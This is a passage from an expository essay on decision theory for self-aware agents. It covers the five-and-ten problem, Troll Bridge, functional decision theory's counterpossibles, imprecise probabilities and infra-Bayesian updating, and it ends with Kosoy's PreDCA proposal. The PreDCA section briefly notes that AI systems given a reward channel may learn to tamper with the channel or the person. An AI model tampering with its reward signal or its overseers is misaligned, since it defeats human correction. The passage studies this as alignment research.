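So taking the $10 is worth 10 − 8 = $2, and the agent takes the $5. The one-in-a-billion chance of a cosmic ray cancels out, so a larger or smaller chance would give the same result. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't necessarily help either. If the agent is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious reasoning can still succeed within that 95 per cent.

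Random exploration makes the small probabilities more informative. The agent occasionally picks an act at random, whatever it believes. Over many rounds, it will sometimes take the $10 with its circuits intact and see that it gains $10. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

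Some acts are too dangerous to try at random. Garrabrant's example is an agent that shuts itself off. An act may also have different consequences when it is random. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a woman applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. If she steals during a rare moment of exploration, the interviewer may not have foreseen it, or may see no point in punishing a single theft. She might then learn that stealing benefits her, even though an interviewer wouldn't hire someone whose code made her steal as a policy.

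A commenter on *Decision Theory* suggested using infinitesimal probabilities instead, so that the agent never explores but also never rules out an act. Garrabrant replied with another example involving twins. Two identical agents each choose between the bills, and both get nothing if their choices differ. Let p be the probability that one agent takes the $10. It can prove that its twin will do the same, so its expected winnings are 5 + 5p. But a Löbian argument may also prove that the twin takes the $5, which would make them 5 − 5p. If the agent falls back on the $5 when its proofs conflict, both twins take the $5, and the proof about the twin is correct. The agent had been told to disregard proofs about its own act, but not proofs about its twin. The commenter answered that the twin also has an infinitesimal chance of exploring, so nobody can prove what it will do. That reply works only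 if we build the same uncertainty into everything in the environment that resembles the agent.

### Troll Bridge

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for agents that must prove their actions will meet some standard. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* Stuart Armstrong's observation that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But reasoning with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty in Troll Bridge, a problem based on results by Sam Eisenstat.

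An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and probability 0 to whatever its logic refutes. It decides as follows:

- If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses. This is the chicken rule.
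- If it gives staying probability 0, it stays.
- Otherwise it picks the act with the higher expected value, conditional on doing that act. In a tie, it stays.

The troll counts crossing because of the chicken rule as a dumb reason. Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The agent can reason like this:

1. Suppose T is provable, and suppose I cross.
2. Since T is provable, I am certain of it, so I expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Then the only thing that could have made me cross is the chicken rule.
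3. So the troll blows up the bridge.
4. Therefore, if T is provable, T is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, T is provable.

The agent is now certain that the bridge would blow up, so it doesn't cross, no matter how confident it was in its own logic beforehand. Even if the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10, which would make crossing an excellent gamble for almost anyone, the agent still wouldn't cross.

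An agent that acts only on proofs has some excuse for not crossing, because the bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, and the agent can't prove that. But an agent that weighs risks should be able to accept a small one. Exploration doesn't solve this if the troll also treats random crossings as dumb. A learning agent of this kind might cross safely many times, then discover the proof and never cross again.

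To decide whether to cross, the agent needs the counterfactual conditional, which describes what would happen if it crossed. Some people find its reasoning perfectly sane, because anyone who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to conclude that something had gone wrong with its logic, and to expect an explosion. That supports the indicative conditional "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", but the two conditionals can differ, as they do for Oswald. Suppose a chess player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. She decides against it because she thinks, "Only bad players put their queen in danger, and a bad player would bungle the checkmate." She has used the move as evidence about herself when she should have worked out what it would lead to.

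Troll Bridge is a particular problem for the chicken rule. We introduced the rule to stop spurious proofs about the two bills, but here it gives the agent a spurious reason to stay.

### Letting conditionals and counterfactuals come apart

One reply is to give the agent counterfactual expectations that it doesn't calculate from its conditional ones. Even if it had proved T, it could expect 10 from crossing and cross for that reason. The troll wouldn't count that as a dumb reason, so the bridge would stand. Step 2 of the argument therefore fails, and T can't be proved this way.

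Without the proof, the agent's conditional expectation doesn't have to be −10 either. The agent can expect 10 from crossing under both ways of supposing that it crosses. The two expectations would differ only if the agent had proved T, which it never does.

The two should agree in real situations, because an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones may be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. The reply avoids this, but it doesn't explain where the right counterfactual expectations come from. A minimal rule is weak centering (if A and "if A were so, B would be so" are both true, so is B), which Leitgeb and Huber gave up. It lets an agent test its counterfactuals about an act by doing the act, but does little to constrain those about acts it never tries. A full theory would need further rules that bring counterfactual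 and conditional expectations together as the agent learns, without making them identical. Nobody has yet written down such rules, so for now we can get the agent to cross the bridge only by choosing its expectations for it.

### Changing what the algorithm outputs

We could also treat the agent's act as we treated the rifleman's shot, by setting it to a new value and leaving the other equations alone. This gives the right answer for the two bills, since setting A to 10 makes U equal to 10. In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, it holds the copy's act fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. Many causal decision theorists accept this result, but Soares and Fallenstein think the method goes wrong here because the copies can't act differently.

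Their other attempt therefore makes the change further back, at a node for the algorithm's output, with arrows from it to the acts of both programs. Setting this node to "cooperate" makes both programs cooperate and gives a payoff of 2, while setting it to "defect" gives a payoff of 1.

However, Soares and Fallenstein don't know how to draw the graph in general. A method would have to recognise the same algorithm when it is written in a different programming language or disguised. If an opponent copies the agent 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the graph also needs a random variable that decides which. The worst problem is that other algorithms may be correlated with the agent's without referring to it, and nobody has said what should happen to their outputs when we change the agent's. We can often find the arrows between physical variables by experiment, but we have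 no such method for logical facts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory relies on this kind of supposition. An agent using it considers an act by supposing that its decision function outputs that act, whereas an agent using causal decision theory supposes that it performs the act. But a mathematical function couldn't have had a different output. So if the function outputs "take the $5", any conditional that begins "if it had output 'take the $10'" is a counterpossible.

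In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a paper for the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium, Kocurek argues that functional decision theory seldom needs counterfactuals with impossible antecedents. The number eight couldn't have been odd, but the number of planets, which is eight, could have been, because there might have been nine. Similarly, "the agent's decision function" can mean this particular function or whichever function the agent happens to use. On the second reading the antecedent is possible, because the agent might have used a different function. Kocurek thinks this reading is enough for the verdicts that supporters of the theory want, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

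The counterpossible returns only if the agent is certain that it would still be using this function even if the output were different. Kocurek says that people are rarely in that position, since they don't know what function describes their decisions. Artificial agents that can read their own source code, which functional decision theory was designed for, may be in that position.

The distinction is helpful, but the second reading leaves open which function our agent would have used if it had used one that outputs "take the $10". If the nearest such function is a damaged version of its present code, the cosmic ray problem returns. If the agent is dealing with an identical program, we also have to ask whether that program would have been different too. It would if someone had made it by copying the agent's code, but perhaps not if two engineers had written the same code independently. So the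 second reading doesn't guarantee that functional decision theory will recommend cooperating with an identical program.

For cases where a counterpossible is unavoidable, Kocurek answers an objection from Wolfgang Schwarz. Suppose we give probability 1 to "A and not A". Then A and not-A must each have probability 1, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Kocurek therefore distinguishes the "not" in the agent's thoughts from the "not" we use to describe the agent. Under the supposition, the agent's "not" can have a nonstandard meaning while ours keeps its ordinary one, so the probabilities as we state them still obey the usual rules.

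This develops the idea, from Kocurek's work with Jerzak, that supposing the impossible means reinterpreting our words. To judge a counterpossible, the agent checks whether the reinterpretations that make the antecedent true also make the consequent true. Kocurek acknowledges that there are vast numbers of them and that context has to determine which are reasonable. He has a good answer to the objection that these probabilities are incoherent, but an agent choosing between two bills still needs someone to tell it which reinterpretations to consider.

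### Runs that the program rules out

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses met a similar problem in designing communication programs, and published a preliminary solution in 1998. In the fuller version, *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018), a sender has to get one bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver. If every message arrives after exactly five rounds, a sender that repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement sends it ten times, and one that stops when it knows the bit has arrived sends it five times. Since delivery is certain, sending it once should be enough.

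No sender can follow the obvious program, "if you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit, do nothing; otherwise send it". If the sender is going to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it should do nothing. If it is never going to send the bit, it knows that the bit won't arrive, so it should send it. A draft of a textbook that Halpern and Moses co-wrote contained this program for several months before they noticed the problem.

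We want the sender to check whether the bit would arrive even if it did nothing now. The material conditional doesn't work for this "if". Whenever the sender sends, "I do nothing now" is false, so the conditional is vacuously true and the program instructs it not to send. If it never sends, the conditional is false and the program instructs it to send. As with the two bills, the problem arises because the agent knows its own act and has only the material conditional to reason with.

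Halpern and Moses use a counterfactual instead and specify how to evaluate it. A run is a complete history of what the sender, the receiver and the communication line do. They include every run that some program could produce under the same delivery conditions, not just those the sender's actual program allows. To suppose that the sender does nothing in this round, they take a run with the same history up to now, have the sender do nothing, and let everyone follow their programs afterwards.

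With these extra runs in the model, the sender no longer knows that it will follow its program. Halpern and Moses handle this with a ranking function like Spohn's. Runs that fit the program get rank 0 and all others get a higher rank, which could be the number of departures from the program. The sender then believes that it will follow its program, and this belief is true in every run where it does. The sender can still consider what would happen if it didn't.

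Suppose the program is in effect "send the bit in the first round and never again". If the sender did nothing in the first round, the bit would never arrive, so the sender should send it. In the second round, the bit is already on its way and would arrive whatever the sender did, so the sender should stop. The result is the single message we wanted.

The counterfactuals depend on the program as well as on the behaviour it produces. "Send if you haven't yet sent anything" also leads to a single message in the first round. But if that sender did nothing in the first round, it would send the bit in the second, and the bit would still arrive. Under Halpern and Moses's counterfactual rule, it therefore shouldn't send in the first round, but its program makes it send.

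In the two-bill problem, the method supposes that the agent reaches the moment of choice as before, takes the $10 and collects $10. This answer is defined and differs from the answer for the $5, and anyone with the same model would reach it without first deciding which bill is better. However, the modeller must say in advance which events are the agent's acts and allow them to vary independently of everything else. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about decision problems in general. When we describe a problem and then ask how different agents would do in it, we have already divided the world into an agent and an environment in which different agents can be placed. Making that division is most of the task, and an agent inside the world has to do it itself. Halpern and Moses also assume that when one agent departs from its program, all the others carry on with theirs, so their method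 treats a prisoner's dilemma with an identical program as causal decision theorists do.

### Thinking of oneself as someone else

In a 2026 proposal, the agent makes this division by thinking of itself as another agent. We often predict what other people would do in situations that will never arise, and we treat our future selves in much the same way. Someone setting an alarm may guess how sleepy she will be in the morning and plan around it. If an agent could use the same methods on itself, it could simulate taking the $10 without first proving that it won't. The proposal doesn't explain how an agent would come to represent part of its own workings as something external, or how it could simulate a world that is larger than itself and contains it.

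It also doesn't specify which other agent to simulate. An exact copy would take the same bill as the original. In the 2018 discussion of *Decision Theory*, a commenter suggested that an agent that knows its own act should think about someone almost like itself, but just different enough to choose differently. Garrabrant replied, "Sure. How do you do that?" The other agent could have a damaged circuit, a liking for $10 bills or a better decision procedure, and each would give a different prediction of what happens after it takes the $10.

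## A predictor who is never wrong: sets of probabilities in place of one

The agent with the two bills had to suppose that it did something its code rules out. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, raises a related difficulty when the predictor is never wrong. As before, the closed box holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor foresaw that the agent would leave the second box and its $1,000 behind.

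| | The predictor foresaw one box | The predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent is certain that it won't get $0 or $1,001,000. But the causal theorist's argument for taking both boxes depends on these outcomes, because it compares the two acts within each column, and each column contains one of them. Conditioning doesn't help an agent that is sure it will take one box, because the probability that the million is there, given that it takes both, is 0/0.

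A single probability measure also requires the agent to assign an exact probability to each prediction, even though it may have no idea what that probability is. Theories of imprecise probability drop this requirement by using a set of measures.

### The worst case over a set

A credal set is a set of probability measures that together represent one state of belief. It is closed and convex, meaning it contains its limits and every mixture of its members. If all an agent knows about a coin is that its chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent's credal set has a measure for each value in that range. A ticket that pays $10 for heads has an expected value between $4 and $6, depending on the measure. The smallest of these values, $4, is the ticket's lower expectation.

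In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon interpret these figures as prices. The agent would buy the ticket for less than $4 and sell it for more than $6, and has no preference in between. If the agent knows only that some event B has happened, its credal set contains every measure that gives B probability 1. The lower expectation of any bet is then its worst payoff within B. They call this a vacuous model.

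A vacuous model is sometimes the right one. In one of their examples, 1 per cent of patients have a disease that a test detects perfectly, but one patient's result is missing. If only positive results go missing, she is ill, and if only negative ones do, she is healthy. Someone who doesn't know how results go missing can say only that the probability that she is ill is between 0 and 1.

Credal sets alone don't change the choice in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the set has a measure for every possible probability that the million is in the closed box, and that on each measure this probability is the same whatever the agent does. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking only the closed box on every measure. In the worst case the closed box is empty, so the agent gets nothing by taking only that box and $1,000 by taking both. To get a different result, we have to use the fact that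 the act and the prediction must match.

### When some members give the event zero

Suppose the agent takes both boxes and, to its astonishment, finds the million there. Whether it should expect the predictor to go wrong again depends on what happened. The predictor may have misread the agent, or it may have read the agent correctly but the agent's hand slipped. Here are three measures that the agent might have started with:

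| | Prediction right | Wrong: predictor misread the agent | Wrong: agent's hand slipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second measure | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Third measure | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Given that the prediction was wrong, the probability of a misreading is 0.008/0.01 = 0.8 under the second measure and 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 under the third. Under the first it is 0/0, which is undefined.

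De Cooman and Zaffalon describe two rules for conditioning a set, both taken from the statistician Peter Walley. Natural extension gives the most cautious answers that are coherent with the original set. If every member gives the event a positive probability, we apply the ratio formula to each member and take the range of results. If any member gives it zero, the answer is vacuous. Regular extension drops the members that give the event zero and conditions the rest. Its answer is vacuous only if no members are left.

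| What the credal set contains | Misreading, by natural extension | Misreading, by regular extension |
|---|---|---|
| Second and third measures, and their mixtures | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| All three measures, and their mixtures | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| First measure only | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The rules disagree only in the middle row. There, a ticket that pays $10 for a misreading has a lower expectation of $0 under natural extension and $5 under regular extension. Natural extension seems too cautious, since two of the three measures give definite expectations conditional on an error and the first doesn't contradict them. De Cooman and Zaffalon point out that one of Walley's own models, for learning from data, needs regular extension because natural extension would make all its conclusions vacuous.

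Under regular extension, though, conclusions can depend heavily on very small probabilities. The set includes mixtures that are almost entirely the first measure, with a very small share of the third. These mixtures can make an error as improbable as we like, yet they still assign probability 0.5 to a misreading given an error. As with the cosmic ray, the tiny probability cancels out. Relying on such small probabilities is reasonable if the agent has grounds for the second and third measures, but not if it included them only to avoid dividing by zero.

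If the predictor is perfect, every member of the agent's credal set assigns probability 0 to an error, and both rules return the range from 0 to 1. This is better than the material conditional, which makes every conditional with a false supposition true, because here only conclusions that hold in every case where the prediction was wrong get probability 1. But the agent can't conclude anything else. Likewise, if every member of the machine's credal set assigns probability 1 to its designer having switched it on, the probability that a colleague did it, given that the designer didn't, could be anything from 0 to 1.

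Other ways of updating a set don't make it easier. One rule in *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) keeps only the members that already gave the new information probability 1, which in our example leaves the empty set. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) uses sets of full conditional probability measures, which, like Popper functions, have a value for every possible supposition. All the conditional lower expectations are then defined, but somebody has to supply the values. The paper also distinguishes an agent's present opinions conditional on an event from the opinions the agent should adopt on learning that the event has happened. It finds no fundamental reason for the two to be the same, especially when the event had probability zero.

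### Bets that are off unless the event happens

We can also describe an agent's beliefs by listing the bets it wants. A bet, called a gamble in this literature, assigns a payoff to each state. The list must include every gamble that might win and can't lose, and no gamble that might lose and can't win. If we add two gambles on the list, or multiply one by a positive number, the result must be on the list too. To condition on an event, we look at the gambles on the list whose payoff is zero whenever the event doesn't happen. We don't divide by the event's probability, so this works even when that probability is zero.

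Suppose two agents are both certain that the predictor will be right. Each wants a gamble if it pays something when the predictor is right, and rejects it if it loses something then. If the gamble pays nothing in that case, the agents weigh up the other two payoffs:

- Agent 1 gives weight 0.8 to the payoff for a misreading and 0.2 to the payoff for a slip.
- Agent 2 gives weight 0.5 to each.

We now offer both agents a gamble that pays $1 for a misreading, costs $3 for a slip, and is called off if the predictor is right. Agent 1 values it at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = $0.20 and wants it. Agent 2 values it at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −$1 and doesn't. But before the prediction, the highest price each agent would pay for any gamble is the amount that gamble pays if the predictor is right. Both agents therefore have the same credal set, which contains only the first measure, even though they disagree about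 what an error would show.

*Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) gives a similar example, credited to Moral, of two lists that have the same lower expectations but differ after conditioning on a null event. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) concludes that sets of desirable gambles can be conditioned on such events without a problem. It also explains why a vacuous answer would often be wrong. If two quantities jointly follow a bell curve, each exact value of the first has probability zero, but the second still follows a bell curve given any of those values.

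The weights 0.8 and 0.2 play the same role as the second measure in a lexicographic list. Like such lists and Popper functions, the framework can represent the answer but doesn't determine it.

*Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change* (Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos, 2025) describes an agent by listing the gambles it accepts and the gambles it desires. An agent accepts a gamble if it is willing to have it, and desires the gamble if it is also unwilling to give it away. When the agent learns that an event has happened, it becomes indifferent between any two gambles that differ only where the event is false. It then accepts a gamble if it had already accepted the version that is called off unless the event happens.

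Coussement and colleagues treat this change as a revision of belief and compare it with the AGM postulates, which we met in the Oswald case. Two of the postulates require the agent simply to add new information that is compatible with its beliefs. These can fail because conditioning a credal set can widen the range of probabilities (dilation), so an agent may lose opinions that the evidence didn't contradict. The researchers prove that all the postulates hold in two special cases, propositional logic and full conditional probabilities.

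An agent can't condition on an event that contradicts its background. The background is the set of preferences the agent finds obvious, such as wanting a sure gain. In ordinary probability theory, this rules out only the impossible event. The agent can therefore condition on the prediction being wrong, even if that has probability zero, but not on 91 being prime.

An agent's other preferences can also prevent it from conditioning on the predictor being wrong. Suppose an agent is certain that the predictor is right and accepts every gamble with an expected value of zero or more. It accepts a gamble that costs $1 if the predictor is wrong and nothing otherwise, because it is sure it will never have to pay. If it then learned that the predictor was wrong, it would be accepting a certain loss. Coussement and colleagues therefore don't allow this agent to condition on an error. Agents 1 and 2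 can do so because they never accepted that gamble.

### Remembering what the other branches were worth

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents that can't describe their whole environment, perhaps because it contains the agent itself or a more powerful predictor. Each hypothesis is roughly a set of measures. A policy is a complete plan for how to act after every possible observation, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case.

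A variant of Daniel Ellsberg's urn illustrates a problem worst-case reasoners have with new information. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $90. If it isn't, the agent is told so and then bets on whether it is red or black, winning $90 if the bet is correct.

Before the draw, the plan to bet on red is worth only $30 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. The plan to bet on black is worth $60 whatever the proportions, since there are 60 black and yellow balls in total. So the agent plans to bet on black. Then it hears that the ball isn't yellow. If it conditions each measure separately, a bet on red is worth at least $30, but a bet on black may be worth nothing, because there may be no black balls. So it abandons its plan, although it knew beforehand that it might hear this.

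The infra-Bayesian update prevents the reversal by adding a constant to each measure. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the basic object as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability measure, λ is a weight and b is a constant. Its value for a payoff f is:

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

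When the agent observes L, each pair changes in two ways:

- λμ keeps only the part where L is true, without being scaled up.
- b increases by λ times the expected payoff from the cases where L is false.

The agent then rescales the whole set so that a payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't affect which choice is best.

If there are k black balls, the yellow balls were worth 60 − k dollars, and this amount becomes the constant. A bet on red is now worth 30 + (60 − k) dollars, which is $30 in the worst case. A bet on black is worth k + (60 − k) = $60, so the agent keeps to its plan. If there is only one measure and payoffs elsewhere don't depend on the agent's plan, the constant is the same for every choice and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

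If a predictor is involved, the constant can depend on what the agent is about to do. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* discusses counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it foresaw that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that conditions on this sees nothing to gain from paying. The infra-Bayesian agent instead compares whole policies. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, where the second term is the constant left over from tails. Refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays.

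Agents that choose this way are called updateless, like those in Wei Dai's theory. Many people find it odd to pay because of how a coin could have landed but didn't. The argument for paying is that an agent with this policy does better on average and would have chosen it before the toss.

### An infinite reward for proving the predictor wrong

For Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian agent's set contains one environment for each possible prediction. Kosoy and Appel handled the combinations of act and prediction that can't occur with the "Nirvana trick", in which the agent gets an infinite reward if its act ever contradicts the prediction.

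| | The predictor foresaw one box | The predictor foresaw both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| The agent takes both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. If ordinary payoffs replaced the infinite ones, the worst cases would be $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent would take both.

So the agent doesn't need a probability for what would happen if it contradicted a perfect predictor. The impossible outcomes have a value so high that they are never the worst case. This works only because the agent chooses by the worst case. An agent that chose by the best case would try to prove the predictor wrong.

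In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist who gives a wrong prediction probability zero makes the same choice for much the same reason. The two approaches differ in counterfactual mugging, where the evidential theorist refuses to pay. They also differ in another problem from *Formalizing Newcombian problems*, called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter only if exactly one of these is true:

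- there are no termites, and the owner will pay the blackmailer $1,000;
- there are termites, and the owner won't pay.

An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. But an owner with this policy gets the letter whenever there are no termites, so the policy costs 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. A policy of refusing costs $10,000 on average, all of it from termites, and the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

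### A test with an imperfect predictor

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner and tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller sums.

| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Takes both | 11 | 1 |

The predictor's accuracy α ranges from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The agent may randomise, taking one box with probability p. The predictor reads p and predicts that the agent will take one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

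If the agent always takes one box, the predictor foresees this with probability α, and the average payoff is 10α. If it always takes both, the predictor wrongly expects one box with probability 1 − α, so the average is:

11(1 − α) + 1 × α = 11 − 10α.

Taking one box is better if 10α is greater than 11 − 10α, which means α must be above 0.55. An agent that takes one box with probability p gets an average payoff of 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11). This rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when it is below, so randomising never helps. At exactly 0.55, all policies are equally good.

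In the simulations, averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent always chose the best policy. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they acknowledge that there was "nothing to be learned". The experiment shows that the program calculates correctly, but it is not evidence that an agent could work out for itself that its choice and the prediction are correlated. Also, unless α is exactly 1, a wrong prediction has positive probability, so the problem of null events doesn't arise.

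Another of their experiments did involve learning, and it shows that worst-case reasoning can lower an agent's score. The agent repeatedly chose between two options, one of which gave a reward more often. In risky worlds, that option also carried a chance of losing 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent started out thinking that only 1 per cent were, its catastrophe rate was 65 per cent, against 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell 39.6 points short of the best possible policy, and the Bayesian agent only 0.4.

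### Does the trick return only what we put in?

Critics object that the Nirvana trick does no more than cross out the two outcomes, out of four, that we have already decided can't happen. We give them an infinite value and then choose a rule that ignores infinite values.

For the original Newcomb's problem, this is true. Crossing out the two outcomes leaves $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, and we can see which is better without a theory of sets of probabilities. The reasoning isn't circular, because we assumed that the predictor is never wrong, which is part of the problem. But crossing out those outcomes doesn't explain why an agent should rule them out when it compares its acts, and a causal decision theorist will say that the agent shouldn't.

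Kosoy answers that infra-Bayesianism is mainly about learning. The usual puzzles assume that the agent already knows how its world works, but Kosoy puts the agent in a repeated game where it has to learn this. Ordinary reinforcement learners reach the best policy in repeated versions of the original Newcomb's problem, but can fail in other games of the same kind. An ideal infra-Bayesian learner provably succeeds in those games under a condition called pseudocausality, though Kosoy describes such a learner as a goal rather than a concrete algorithm.

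The condition excludes a version of the problem in which the trick fails. In that version, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. The perfect predictor puts the million there only if it foresees that the agent would take one box on seeing the money.

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | What the agent really gets | Worst case with the trick |
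|---|---|---|---|
| takes one | takes one | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| takes one | takes both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| takes both | takes one | $0 | $0 |
| takes both | takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The second and fourth policies tie for the best worst case, although the second actually earns $999,000 more. They tie because of an environment in which the predictor wrongly expects an agent with the second policy to take both boxes on seeing the million. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent sees this, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The agent never has the chance to prove the predictor wrong, so it never gets the infinite reward, and this impossible environment remains the policy's worst case.

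Roughly, a problem is pseudocausal if every worse policy differs from the best one in at least one situation that the worse policy doesn't prevent. The transparent-boxes problem doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that always takes both boxes never sees the million, and it differs from the second policy only in what it would do if it did. Critics take this failure as a sign that the trick doesn't provide a theory of counterfactuals, because it fails when the answer depends on what the agent would do in a situation that doesn't arise.

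Adding a little noise removes the problem. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the box 1 per cent of the time even when it expects the agent to take both boxes. An agent with the second policy then has a 1 per cent chance of seeing the million, taking one box and proving the predictor wrong. A 1 per cent chance of an infinite reward still has infinite expected value, so the false prediction is no longer the worst case.

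### Measures that lose weight

Kosoy also replies that the infinite reward is unnecessary if we allow more general measures. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* does this with measures whose total may be less than 1. The difference from 1 represents the probability of a logical contradiction. When the agent's act contradicts the prediction, that branch ends and its weight is removed from the total.

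This version counts losses instead of rewards, so the worst case is the largest expected loss. Let $1,000,000 be a loss of 0 and $1,000 a loss of 1:

- If the agent takes one box, its loss is 0 when the predictor foresaw one box. If the predictor foresaw both, nothing is left of the branch, so it also contributes 0. The worst case is 0.
- If the agent takes both, its loss is 1 when the predictor foresaw both, and the other branch contributes 0. The worst case is 1.

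So the agent takes one box without any infinities. This seems less contrived than the trick, since a contradiction now gets zero weight instead of an infinite reward. But an outcome with zero weight adds no loss, which makes it as good as the best possible outcome, and the modeller must still specify which acts contradict which predictions. The critics' objection to the original Newcomb's problem therefore also applies to this version.

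The finite version also needs more than one round to handle noisy transparent boxes. In a single round, an environment that makes the false prediction loses only 1 per cent of its weight, and the two policies still tie. The losses compound over many rounds, so an environment that made the same false prediction every time would keep 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, of its weight after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. With enough rounds, the best policy is to take one box on seeing the million. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* states a general theorem that the agent's worst-case loss approaches the true optimum in the long run for pseudocausal problems.

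With a perfect predictor and transparent boxes, Kosoy was inclined to think that we shouldn't expect an agent to succeed. The best policy specifies what to do on seeing the million, but an agent may believe a hypothesis that gives this observation zero probability. If the agent sees the million anyway, it has to discard the hypothesis and rely on others if it is to learn. Kosoy thinks that an agent which kept to its original plan would be "too updateless". A critic replied that a good learner should solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy later noted that an agent following infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory behind the case of the machine that works out who made it, would behave differently and take one box in a repeated version of the problem.

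## A machine that works out who made it: Kosoy's precursor test

In 2022 Kosoy proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a way for an AI to find out whom to serve. The AI first looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from ever running. It then picks out its user from among them, infers what the user wants from the user's behavior, and pursues that.

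Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, explains the appeal of PreDCA. Many designs rely on a person to send the AI rewards or instructions, and the AI may learn to tamper with the channel or the person. PreDCA has no such channel. The AI also infers the user's aims only from what the user did before the AI existed, so it gains nothing by changing the user later.

A machine that is certain its designer switched it on can recognise the designer as a precursor only by supposing that the designer didn't switch it on.

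### Which programs does a universe run?

PreDCA relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework that Kosoy and Appel published in 2021. Most theories of learning agents describe the world in terms of the agent's own observations and actions. Kosoy tells Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that such an agent can't even ask what led to its existence, because nothing before its first observation is defined. A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from outside. It covers two things together:

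- the computational universe, which is a list of what every program outputs;
- the physical state, which is a complete history of the physical world.

Formally, the hypothesis is a set of measures over pairs of these, and the measures may add up to less than 1, as in the finite version of Newcomb's problem. A set lets the agent leave a program's output open without giving it a probability.

Suppose the designer's program outputs "press" or "leave", and the machine's program outputs "left" or "right", depending on which arm it will lift. Here is a hypothesis on which the switch decides everything:

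| Designer's program | Machine's program | Physical state |
|---|---|---|
| press | left | hand moves, left arm rises |
| press | right | hand moves, right arm rises |
| leave | left | hand stays still, machine stays off |
| leave | right | hand stays still, machine stays off |

The bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and works out which programs the universe runs. Intuitively, a universe runs a program if the physical world would have looked different had the program's output been different. In a simple case like ours, we take a physical state and list all the computational universes that the hypothesis allows with it. A program runs in that state exactly when they all agree on its output.

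When the machine stays off, its program could have output either "left" or "right", so the program isn't running. The designer's program is running, because "leave" is the only output that fits. When the left arm rises, both programs are running.

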